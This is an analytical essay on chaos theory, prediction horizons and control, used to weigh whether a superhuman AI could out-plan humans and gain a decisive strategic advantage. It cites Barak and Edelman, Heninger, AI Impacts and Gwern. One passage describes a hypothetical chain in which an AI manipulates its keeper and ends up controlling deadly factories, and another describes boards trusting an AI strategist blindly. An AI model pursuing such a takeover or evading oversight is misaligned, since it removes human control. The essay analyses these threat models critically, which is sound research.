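# Engineering predictability: whether a capable agent can reshape its environment to see further ahead

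## What sets how far ahead anyone can predict

Engineering predictability means making a system easier to forecast by acting on it, rather than by measuring it more finely or modelling it better. With a thermostat, for example, a homeowner can forecast the living-room temperature on a given afternoon next January to within a degree or so, even though nobody can forecast the outdoor temperature that far ahead. The general question is how much, if at all, an agent can reduce the unpredictability around it.

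What limits prediction matters to the dispute over whether a superhuman AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others combined. (The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term more strictly, as complete world domination.) Plans to gain such a lead take years and depend on markets, governments and many other people, all of which are hard to forecast. If the limit on foresight is fixed, a far more intelligent planner can see only a little further ahead than a human. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, therefore expect diminishing returns to intelligence in long-range strategy. That conclusion no longer follows if planners can extend the limit by changing the world, and more capable planners can extend it further.

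### The horizon formula

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. Such a system can still be deterministic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains, the same exact state always leads to the same future, but nobody ever knows the exact state.

The encyclopedia's example is the logistic map, x(t+1) = αx(t)(1 − x(t)), where x lies between zero and one and α is a setting between one and four. Changing α alone can change how far ahead anyone can predict x. With α at 4, a small error in x doubles at each step on average, so a measurement accurate to one part in a thousand is no help in predicting x after about ten steps. Lowering α to 2.5 makes x settle at 0.6 wherever it starts, and errors near that value halve at each step, so anyone can forecast x a million steps ahead.

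To get from this to a horizon, write δ for the error in the initial measurement and λ for the error growth rate, the average exponential rate at which a small forecast error grows (mathematicians call it the largest Lyapunov exponent). After a time t the error is roughly δe^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

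T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is the error from always predicting the long-run average, then T is the prediction horizon, the longest lead time at which a forecast of the quantity is still more accurate than that average.

Suppose errors double every two days, so the growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day, and the tolerable error is 128 times the initial error. The error reaches that limit after seven doublings, so the prediction horizon is 14 days. Halving the initial error adds one doubling, or two days. Making the instruments a thousand times more accurate adds about ten doublings, or 20 days. Halving the growth rate doubles the original horizon to 28 days.

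In this example, thousandfold better instruments still extend the horizon further than halving the growth rate λ does, to 34 days rather than 28. Halving λ becomes the better option at longer horizons, because it has the same effect as squaring Δ/δ. For a forecaster who already sees 60 days ahead, it adds another 60, and matching that gain through measurement alone would take instruments about a billion times better. The two kinds of gain also compound, because once errors take four days to double, each further halving of the initial error adds four days to the horizon.

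A doubling time of two days is about right for weather. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz compared forecasts that the European weather centre had made for the same day at different ranges, over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, and estimated that small errors doubled in 2.4 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives 33 to 37 hours for current AI weather models. Lorenz also found that errors grow more slowly as they get bigger. He fitted the curve dE/dt = aE − bE², in which the second term stops growth once the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a randomly chosen weather map. The horizon formula has no such term, so it is reliable only while errors are small compared with the system's full range of behaviour.

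### A limit that better measurement cannot move

According to the formula, a forecaster can extend T without limit by reducing δ, but δ must shrink exponentially as T grows. In 1969 Lorenz argued that in a system like the atmosphere T has a limit however small δ is, because the atmosphere has motions of many sizes and errors in the small ones grow fastest.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives the plainest account of the argument that finer weather models can't extend forecasts indefinitely. A low-pressure system contains clouds, the clouds contain eddies, and errors in the smaller features double sooner. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, ignores whatever happens inside each box, and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes makes the remaining errors start at a smaller scale, where they grow twice as fast, so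 the forecast gains only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three quarters. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) days, which never passes 14 however small the boxes become.

Turbulence theory gives the same result. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single growth rate with one that depends on the size of the error, λ(δ). Across most of the range that matters in a turbulent flow, λ(δ) rises as 1/δ² when the error shrinks. The time an error takes to grow from δ to Δ is then proportional to Δ² − δ². Even when δ is zero, this time is finite, roughly the time the largest eddies take to turn over. More generally, *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states that the prediction horizon is strictly finite whenever the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink.

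At scales below the smallest eddies, the error's growth rate stops climbing and the logarithmic formula applies again. For an ordinary wind of ten metres a second, the estimates that Valadão and colleagues use imply that gaining one turnover time this way would take an initial error smaller than the wind speed by a factor with more than 13,000 zeros. The random motion of molecules is far larger than such an error, so the formula has no practical use here.

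It is less settled how strictly these limits apply to the real atmosphere than the popular butterfly image suggests. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have the property Lorenz described. Vonich and Hakim (2025) also challenge the usual figure of two weeks in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and repeatedly adjusted its starting states for dates in 2020 until the forecasts best matched the weather that followed. Forecasts from the adjusted states kept some skill for 33 days, while earlier estimates of the limit ranged from about 15 to about 23 days. Forecasters can't use the method yet because it needs the future weather as an input, but the result is evidence that such starting states exist. Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors disturb the large scales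 less than Lorenz supposed.

That reading may be right, but GraphCast is poorly suited to testing it. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI weather models learn from coarse data that omits small, fast motions, so they lack the extremely rapid early error growth on which the 1969 argument depends. In a simplified test system, a model trained on coarse data learned an error growth rate about eight times smaller than the true one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models have the same difficulty reproducing the growth of very small errors. When Vonich and Hakim fed their adjusted states into a second model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, so much of the gain was specific to GraphCast. The limit may well be longer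 than two weeks, but nobody has yet shown how to forecast beyond that using measurements made in real time.

### Exact states and coarse outcomes

These limits apply to predicting the exact state of a system, such as where each storm will be on a given day. Many plans require much less detail. A coarse outcome is a broad feature of the future, such as which of two regimes a system will be in, and it can be predictable much further ahead. Even in the 1969 calculation, the horizon ranged from about an hour for single clouds to a few weeks for the largest patterns.

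Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, accepted a limit of a few weeks for day-to-day weather but asked whether someone could still forecast that the next winter would be colder than normal. He pointed out that this depends on how slowly large errors approach their maximum size, and that the fast growth of small errors may be a poor guide to that rate. Sea-surface temperature changes slowly, and the average weather may follow it. Some systems also stay in one regime for a very long time before switching to another. His extreme example was the forecast that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now, which is almost sure to be right and requires no knowledge of individual storms.

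Ignoring detail can even improve a forecast of this kind. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared the published versions of Pangu-Weather, which use different time steps. The version with one-day steps forecast the large-scale pattern usefully for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. Their explanation is that the coarser model learns the average effect of the small motions without taking on their errors.

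Coarse outcomes are not always easier to predict than exact ones. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson point to chaotic systems whose long-run statistics also drift unpredictably, and to others that can end up in any of several regimes depending on how they start. When a tiny initial difference decides the regime, the coarse outcome is as hard to predict as the exact one. A war whose outcome depends on a single battle may be like this. So a claim that the world is or is not predictable means little unless it specifies the quantity being predicted and the tolerable error.

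### Forecasting a system while acting on it

The formula takes λ and δ as given and gives only how long a forecast lasts. That suits a weather forecaster, who observes the weather without changing it. An agent with a plan usually also acts on the system it is predicting, so it causes some of the motion it wants to forecast.

Lorenz came close to this point in the 1975 paper. He separated forecasts of what will happen from forecasts of what would happen under a stated condition; his example was a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He also allowed that a system whose irregular motion comes wholly from outside forcing might be highly predictable if somebody specified the forcing in advance. He did not pursue this case, because in nature the forcing is itself unpredictable. But the case applies to an agent that does the forcing, because the agent knows the schedule, at least for as long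 as it can keep to it.

Palmer stresses that predictability varies from one state of a system to another. In Lorenz's simplest model, uncertainty hardly grows from some starting points but spreads across the whole range of possible states from others. An agent that can keep a system in its calmer states can therefore predict further ahead without better instruments. It can also use feedback control, measuring the system repeatedly and correcting it each time before errors grow large, as experimenters do to hold chaotic systems on a regular course. Or it can redesign the system, changing its lasting features so that errors grow more slowly or die out without further correction, as they do when α is lowered from 4 to 2.5. Reshaping the environment means using any of these methods, or rules and standards, on the world around the agent.

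To state the thesis exactly, let π be the agent's policy, the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. Let w be the disturbance, the fresh error that outside shocks add per unit of time. The error E then starts at δ and grows as dE/dt = λE + w, and solving for the time at which it reaches Δ gives

T(π) = (1/λ) ln[(Δ + w/λ) / (δ + w/λ)],

where λ, δ and w may each depend on π. With no disturbances this is the earlier formula. If any of the three does depend on the policy then, in general, so does T. Predictability of that sort is endogenous: it depends on what agents do, as opposed to being fixed by the system alone.

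The disturbance term can matter more than the initial error. If shocks in the 14-day example add as much error each day as the first measurement contained, the horizon drops to about ten days. A perfect initial measurement would recover less than one of the four lost days, and halving the shocks would recover more than that. If the policy makes λ negative, the error stops growing once it reaches w/|λ|. If both that level and the initial error are below Δ, the horizon is unlimited while the arrangement lasts. Under feedback control, it lasts until the corrections stop, but a redesign can keep working after the agent stops attending to it.

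The conditional is nearly trivial mathematically, and hardly anyone would deny it. People disagree about how much a real agent can change λ and w, and what resources that would take, when other agents have policies of their own and some prefer to be hard to predict.

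## The view that chaos limits every planner alike

People who expect AI to become highly capable can still believe in a fixed limit on prediction. In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman fully expected AI to surpass humans in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific research within a few decades. They made one exception, for setting a company's or country's strategy over many years. They argue that a superhuman AI would gain little from its intelligence in that work because it faces the same prediction horizon as everyone else.

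### Diminishing returns at long range

Barak and Edelman begin by distinguishing short-horizon tasks from long-term strategy. People can judge the result of a short-horizon task, such as writing a piece of software or designing a bridge, soon after they finish it. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design under load before building it. By contrast, nobody can confidently assess a long-term strategy, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over the next decade, until the company has carried it out.

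Intelligence helps a strategist mainly by improving predictions of where each option would lead, and it helps less the further ahead those predictions look. At short range, a sophisticated forecaster with plenty of data easily beats a simple rule of thumb, such as always predicting the long-run average. Past the prediction horizon, nobody beats the rule, and applying it takes only moderate ability. Barak and Edelman don't claim that economies or governments meet the mathematical definition of a chaotic system. They assume only that small initial differences grow large, which they expect wherever many people react to one another.

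They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies unusually accurate forecasters. He advises forecasters to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and those on which no amount of analysis beats chance, and to spend their effort on the ones in between.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that working out the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system can itself take great skill. The ability needed for the best possible performance therefore doesn't have to fall at long range, although the benefit of each further increase in intelligence does.

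Barak and Edelman then compare an AI that sets its own long-term strategy with humans who set theirs with the help of short-term AI. People who worry about an AI takeover often picture a superhuman AI against humans as they are today, but by the time such a system exists, humans will also have AI that is superhuman at short-horizon tasks, including finding security flaws and monitoring other AI systems. Both sides have similar tools for everything except strategy, so the AI needs a large advantage in strategy to win decisively, and it doesn't have one if returns diminish with the horizon.

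### The chief executive and the adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and recommends it for a reason the chief executive can check, such as that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. In the second, the AI chief executive picks whatever strategy its calculations favour over the long term. That strategy may have no short explanation, just as a chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has found an answer to each possible reply, and to each reply after that. The strategy also works only if the firm keeps following it, so the board has to trust the AI blindly.

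Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games. A chess program can search many moves deep because the rules never change and both players can see the whole board. In business, one unforeseen event early in the plan can make all the later branches irrelevant. They allow that an AI might have superhuman intuition instead, but they saw no sign of it in deep learning at the time. They add that the instincts of great executives often concern which measure to put first, such as market share over profit, more than particular decisions.

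The human-led firm is harder to define than it looks. A chief executive who read all day might get through a thousand pages of reports, which would leave out most of the company's information, whereas an AI could take in nearly all of the company's data directly. If the extra information improves the central decisions, the AI-led firm has an advantage in strategy after all. If it improves only the many smaller decisions that short-term AIs make, the human-led firm keeps pace, but the human at the top may do little except approve the results. Barak replied that information processing doesn't limit people in such jobs. He could imagine an AI ten times better than himself at proving theorems, but he doubted that it would be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president.

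### The Swedish scores

Barak and Edelman cite scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests as evidence that intelligence helps less in strategy than in technical work. A study by Dal Bó and colleagues gives the average scores of men in various elite occupations, along with what the men earned.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
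|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large firms score lower than doctors on tests of cognitive ability but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to running a company, the heads of large firms would come from the top one in a thousand in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Firms that pay so well would presumably hire cleverer people if they did the job better.

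The scores don't support that conclusion. A company that wants charisma and experience as well as intelligence will rarely find someone extreme in all three. Only about one man in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. If the job also calls for someone in the top tenth for persuasiveness and the top tenth for ambition, and the traits are unrelated, only about one man in 74,000 meets all three requirements. The average intelligence score of people who get the job would then be well under three standard deviations above the mean, even if every extra point of intelligence made a better executive. AI Impacts makes the same objection, noting that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would also explain the figures.

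The table contains some evidence for the other side. Among heads of firms, the average score rises with firm size, from 0.4 to 0.85, as one would expect if intelligence helped in running something complicated. The data also cover only humans, so they are a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. Barak accepted that he couldn't rule out a jump in ability at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, though he saw no evidence for one. Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, but argued that even if smarter executives would do better, short-term AI might be able to provide all of that improvement.

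### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Nobody can calculate the limit on running a company, but in a simple enough system the limit can be calculated from the geometry. Heninger (2023) did this for an idealised pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces perfectly. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

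Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Balls leave a surface at the same angle at which they arrive, so the two paths now diverge by an angle of 2dθ. When the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

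2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db,

because cos θ is never more than one. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five.

Heninger starts with an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball is heading for the centre of the next disk, the other misses that disk.

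This is the horizon formula with bounces in place of days, and extra precision helps just as little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can no longer predict its path by the fourth bounce. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine bounces.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow an ordinary 80-gram pinball to be placed millions of times more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger takes as the best precision quantum mechanics allows. With this finer placement, the same arithmetic gives a prediction horizon of a little over 20 bounces, less than double the horizon at his limit. The correction somewhat strengthens his case, since even with this precision no intelligence could launch the ball and predict its fiftieth bounce.

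AI Impacts contrasts pinball with noughts and crosses and chess. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not play any better. The best human chess players left a lot of room for improvement, and computers have been ahead of them since 1997. In pinball, a superintelligence could improve only a little on the best humans because nobody can predict the ball's path far ahead.

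Whether long-term strategy is more like chess or pinball depends largely on people, since most plans depend on how others will react. AI Impacts estimates that in brain tissue that behaves chaotically, small errors typically grow large in less than a second. Even a perfect copy of such a brain would soon stop matching the original, so an AI couldn't choose its words by testing them on a simulation of the listener. AI Impacts uses this to argue against stories in which an AI makes one remark to its keeper, which changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person and starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with the AI in control of deadly factories. The AI's prediction would fail because some step in the chain would be chaotic.

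People are also predictable in many ways, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Some of the brain's activity isn't chaotic, and some of its chaotic activity has steady statistics. The objection doesn't apply to a plan that needs only ordinary behaviour from people, such as taking a well-paid job.

### What better forecasting has gained so far

Weather forecasting is a good test of what better prediction can achieve by itself, because AI has improved it so quickly. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted from the start that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according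 to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Meteorologists regard this extra day as a remarkable advance, but a plan to gain a decisive strategic advantage would take years.

Even if a planner can extend its forecasts by only a day, that day can be very valuable. A city can use it to evacuate, and an army that knows the weather a day further ahead than its enemy can use that advantage to choose when to attack.

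AI has caught up with the best human forecasters on political and economic events in little more than a year. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system, but *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark.

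Metaculus runs these contests by season, so they test forecasts over weeks and months. They can't show how AI compares with humans at five or ten years, and these systems are too new to have a record at that range. Wilson's scores go back only to 2024. The current tie could mean that humans and AI are both close to a ceiling, or that AI is passing the human level on its way up. If the AI systems stay roughly level with the professionals over the next few seasons while their underlying models keep improving, that will be fairly good evidence of a ceiling.

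Trading profits suggest that AI can predict better than humans, at least at short range. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports one founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another's that his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believes them both. Gains like these mean that other traders were missing much that was predictable. The Kalshi account grew about 57,000-fold through a series of short-range bets, which didn't require anyone to predict years ahead. Barak and Edelman can accept this, because they count picking stocks for next week as a short-term goal and expect AI to excel at such goals. They also expect humans to have the same AI working for them.

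### Growth that does not settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. A chaotic system loses all trace of its starting state when its motion stays within bounds. Temperatures vary within a certain range, and after long enough the odds of each temperature are the same whatever the starting weather. Resources and technology have no such bounds at any scale that matters now. Economic output and technical progress have grown for a long time without settling into a fixed distribution. Physical limits must eventually stop this growth, but humanity is far from them, and Kosoy thinks an AI therefore has ample room to out-plan people over the long term.

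Barak replied that the future has two components. One is a trend that keeps moving, but a fairly simple rule can predict it about as well as anything can. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise over the long run. He added that noise affects complicated rules more than simple ones, and cited theorems from the analysis of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn many yes-or-no inputs into a single yes-or-no answer.

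A small example shows what he means. Suppose a planner has 101 yes-or-no facts, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A rule based on which answer is more common still gives the correct result about 95 per cent of the time. A rule based on whether the number of yeses is odd gives the wrong result after any single mistake and is correct only about 56 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. A strategy that depends on a long sequence of exact moves and countermoves resembles the odd-or-even rule.

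Kosoy remained unconvinced and wanted a more rigorous version of the claim. She also pointed out that processes in the world run at many speeds. The fast ones settle into a state that then steers the slower ones. A planner can therefore start from the slow processes and work backwards to what has to happen soon.

Barak's reply is a good account of forecasting a trend, but it doesn't cover who gains from the trend. A small early advantage can compound in a growing economy, whereas it fades in a bounded chaotic system. If two firms start out equal and one grows at 4 per cent a year while the other grows at 3, the faster firm is 62 per cent larger after 50 years. Its managers can build that lead without a forecast for year 50 if they have a way of growing slightly faster that keeps working. If greater intelligence supplies one, diminishing returns to prediction won't prevent a large lead.

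### What these authors concede

AI Impacts accepts much of the premise but still thinks humans with narrow AI are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence. Humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. By this reasoning, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson also allow that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns in chaotic motion that humans have missed.

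They also concede that people can sometimes avoid chaos. Heninger's pinball calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball between bounces. He notes that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They score most of their points where the ball moves predictably, and they keep it away from the rest of the table. Heninger sees this as a way of working within the limit on prediction, but his critics think it refutes him.

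AI Impacts gives two examples from outside games. Traffic flow can probably become chaotic, but city planners try to keep it smooth. The weather is also partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, but controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day as new errors grew.

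## The view that a capable agent can change its own horizon

Around 1950, more than a decade before Lorenz found chaos in weather equations, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk at Princeton on what large computers could do for meteorology. The physicist Freeman Dyson heard it and later summed up its message in his book *Infinite in All Directions*: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." People often attribute versions of this line to von Neumann, but the words are Dyson's, according to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*.

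As Dyson remembered the talk, a computer would divide the atmosphere into stable and unstable regions. Forecasters would predict the weather in the stable regions. In the unstable ones, a small push in the right place would steer the weather as people wanted. Aircraft carrying smoke generators would supply that push by warming or cooling chosen patches of air, and could stop a hurricane by cooling the air before it rose and formed a vortex. Von Neumann expected good enough computers within ten years and routine weather control during the 1960s. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), he listed weather modification as a possible outcome when he applied for money to produce the first computer forecasts.

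His own 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is more cautious. Most of it concerns the dangers of rapid technical progress, including nuclear war, but one part discusses controlling weather and climate, for instance by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over ice fields so that they reflect less sunlight and melt. He thought this would cost about as much as building a railway system, and that intervention might also correct hurricanes or at least weaken them. But he wrote that the main difficulty was predicting in detail what such a drastic intervention would do. He thought control depended on prediction, and he expected meteorologists to become good enough at prediction to make control possible.

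### Why one small push is not enough

In 2009 Dyson concluded that von Neumann had been wrong because he didn't know about chaos. Dyson argued that a small push to a chaotic system usually moves it onto another path that is just as unpredictable. Lorenz (1972) had made a related point in his talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He said that if one flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and so can the flaps of millions of other butterflies. Someone who releases a butterfly therefore doesn't know how it will affect the weather.

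The horizon formula shows how large a push must be for an agent to predict its effect. Suppose the agent pushes the system by an amount p and measures the starting state with an error δ. After a time t, the push has shifted the outcome by about pe^(λt), and the agent's uncertainty about the outcome is about δe^(λt). The ratio between them stays at p/δ, so a push smaller than the measurement error changes the future, but the agent can't tell how. With fresh shocks, the push has to exceed δ + w/λ instead of δ.

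In the earlier example, errors double every two days and the tolerable error is 128 times the initial one. A push four times the size of the measurement error shifts the weather by the tolerable amount after ten days, when the uncertainty is a quarter the size of the shift. A push only as large as the measurement error takes 14 days, and by then the uncertainty is as large as the shift. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* called chaotic systems "steerable" because anyone who knows the state and the dynamics can move them with arbitrarily weak influence. That is true, but weaker influence requires more exact knowledge.

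Dyson's objection is a good one against a single push but much weaker against a series, because the agent can measure again after each push and correct whatever went wrong. Takemasa Miyoshi, who works on weather prediction at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, develops this idea in *A duality principle for chaotic systems*. Weather centres already keep their models close to the real atmosphere by correcting them with each new batch of observations. RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) describes control as the same procedure in reverse, with the agent intervening in the real atmosphere to keep it close to a chosen simulation. The agent can choose a simulation that is easier to follow than the path the weather would otherwise take.

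The two procedures don't match exactly. *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) reports that in a simple chaotic model with three variables, intervening in one particular variable is enough to control the whole system, although observing only that variable isn't enough to track it.

### Gwern's reply to the pinball argument

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, accepts the arithmetic in Heninger's pinball calculation but thinks it has nothing to do with skill. The calculation describes an idealised table with no player. Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion if the ball had become unpredictable after 120 bounces instead of 12, so the specific number adds nothing to the argument.

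Better pinball players score higher, and experts who trap the ball and repeatedly shoot the same ramp can keep scoring almost indefinitely. Gwern writes that the best can play for days without losing a ball and stop because they are tired. On some machines, the score counter overflows before the player tires. Heninger had remarked that this style of play is boring, but Gwern replies that boredom would not limit an agent that only wants points.

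Heninger's argument depends on the premise that nobody can plan to do consistently well without predicting what will happen. Gwern gives a counterexample even simpler than pinball, in which an agent has two buttons. The first starts a process that is unpredictable even a single step ahead, and the second gives the largest possible reward. The agent should always press the second button, and it never has to learn anything about the process the first one starts.

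Gwern also argues that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. On Heninger's table, for example, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, and the forecast fails when the error exceeds the disk's radius of 20 millimetres. A player could correct the ball between bounces, using a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. If the error grows exactly fivefold, correcting after every bounce requires moving the ball only half a millimetre. Waiting for three bounces requires moving it 12.5 millimetres, and after four it is too late, because the ball may already have missed a disk. With a camera ten times less accurate, the player can still keep control by moving the ball five millimetres after every bounce, but waiting for two bounces is too long.

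If τ is the time between corrections, the player needs δe^(λτ) to stay below Δ, which means τ must be shorter than the prediction horizon T. The controller still needs a forecast, but only as far as its next correction. How hard something is to predict does affect how hard it is to control, since a shorter horizon calls for faster corrections, and some corrections take years to have any effect. Another of Heninger's critics went too far in claiming that the two are unrelated.

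Gwern's best example of speed is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Without control, the plasma would escape within milliseconds. Sensors track its position and shape, and a control system adjusts the currents in the magnets thousands of times a second. The control system isn't very sophisticated, but it is fast enough to correct errors while they are still small. The plasma is still only partly predictable, since turbulence continues inside it and operators sometimes lose control of the whole plasma.

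Gwern mentions a robot hand that works on the same principle. It beats people at rock-paper-scissors without modeling human psychology. A high-speed camera detects which shape the opponent's hand is forming, and the robot responds before the opponent can notice.

Examples like these support the case for a superhuman strategist less than they seem to. Speed isn't the same as intelligence, and humans built these controllers and use them. Barak and Edelman expect humans to have AI that is superhuman at short-horizon tasks, so they would expect humans to have the fastest controllers too. An AI gains an advantage this way only if it can act where humans can't, or if humans slow their own controllers by insisting on approving each correction.

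His hurricane example relies less on speed. An agent that wants to prevent hurricane damage could try to disrupt the warm air months before a storm forms, or steer the storm later. If neither is feasible, it could change tax and insurance policy decades in advance, so that governments stop subsidising holiday homes on the coast and fewer people live in the storm's path. This policy change doesn't require forecasting any particular storm, but it does require predicting that people will respond to higher premiums, which is fairly safe, and that legislatures will leave the policy alone for thirty years, which is much less safe.

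### An argument that would also rule out humans

Others on Gwern's side argue that the pessimistic case proves too much, because every step of its crudest form applies equally to humans, who have outwitted every other species. That form holds that no superintelligence could outwit humanity, because plans depend on prediction, and chaotic systems are common and cannot be predicted far ahead, so nobody can plan very far.

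To avoid this result, the pessimist has to add that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularity in the world and that what remains is mostly chaos. That is hard to defend because it would imply that human progress is about to stop, which few pessimists believe. It would also require showing that people can't work around the remaining chaotic systems or alter them. Without such a proof, the argument goes, people can only guess how much regularity is left and have no good reason to be confident that it is very little.

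I think of the comparison with other apes as the hardest case for the pessimist.

Early humans faced the same unpredictable weather as other apes and were hardly better at forecasting it. They became far more powerful anyway, partly because they built shelters and stored food, so they no longer needed to know when the next storm or drought would come.

The argument works well against the claim that chaos makes superintelligence impossible, but Barak and Edelman claim only that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. They can accept that plenty of regularity is left to find, as long as humans with short-term AI can find it too. And even if we have no reason to think that little regularity remains, that doesn't give us a reason to expect a lot. The argument does show that the pessimist needs evidence about particular systems, because the mathematics of chaos alone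 isn't enough to determine how much a more intelligent agent would gain.

### Four different operations

Proponents of this view conflate four ways of coping with unpredictability. These require different amounts of resources, and an example of one is weak evidence that another will work.

An agent can lengthen its horizon by staying out of unpredictable regions, as a pinball player does by keeping the ball on the ramps. Errors grow slowly on the ramps, so the player can predict the ball's actual path further ahead, but the rest of the table remains as unpredictable as before. This works only if the agent can get what it wants without entering the unpredictable regions, so it isn't an option for a government that must fight battles to win a war.

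Gwern argues that a system that is extremely sensitive where it crosses from one regime to another must be extremely insensitive elsewhere, so an agent can look for the crossings and stay away from them. But some systems are sensitive everywhere. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between zero and one and drops the whole-number part. Small errors double at every step wherever the number starts, so the agent has no insensitive region to stay in.

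The claim is more plausible for some coarse outcomes. In *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for "fate boundaries", lines in the surrounding winds that separate storms heading for very different places. For Typhoon Khanun in August 2023, they calculated paths from pairs of points 50 kilometres apart, on either side of one such line. Five days later the paths in each pair were about 1,000 kilometres apart, with one reaching China and the other turning towards Japan. Their map of every place where neighbouring paths separate quickly was crowded with lines, but two stood out near the storm when they counted only separation towards different destinations. Small differences could therefore change Khanun's exact position almost everywhere, but could change which country it would hit only near a few narrow boundaries.

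Feedback control lengthens the horizon for the controlled quantity for as long as the corrections continue, but the corrections remain hard to predict. A homeowner with a thermostat can't forecast how much heat the boiler will have to supply on a given day next January, because that depends on the weather. The agent therefore needs enough spare capacity to correct for the worst shock it is likely to meet.

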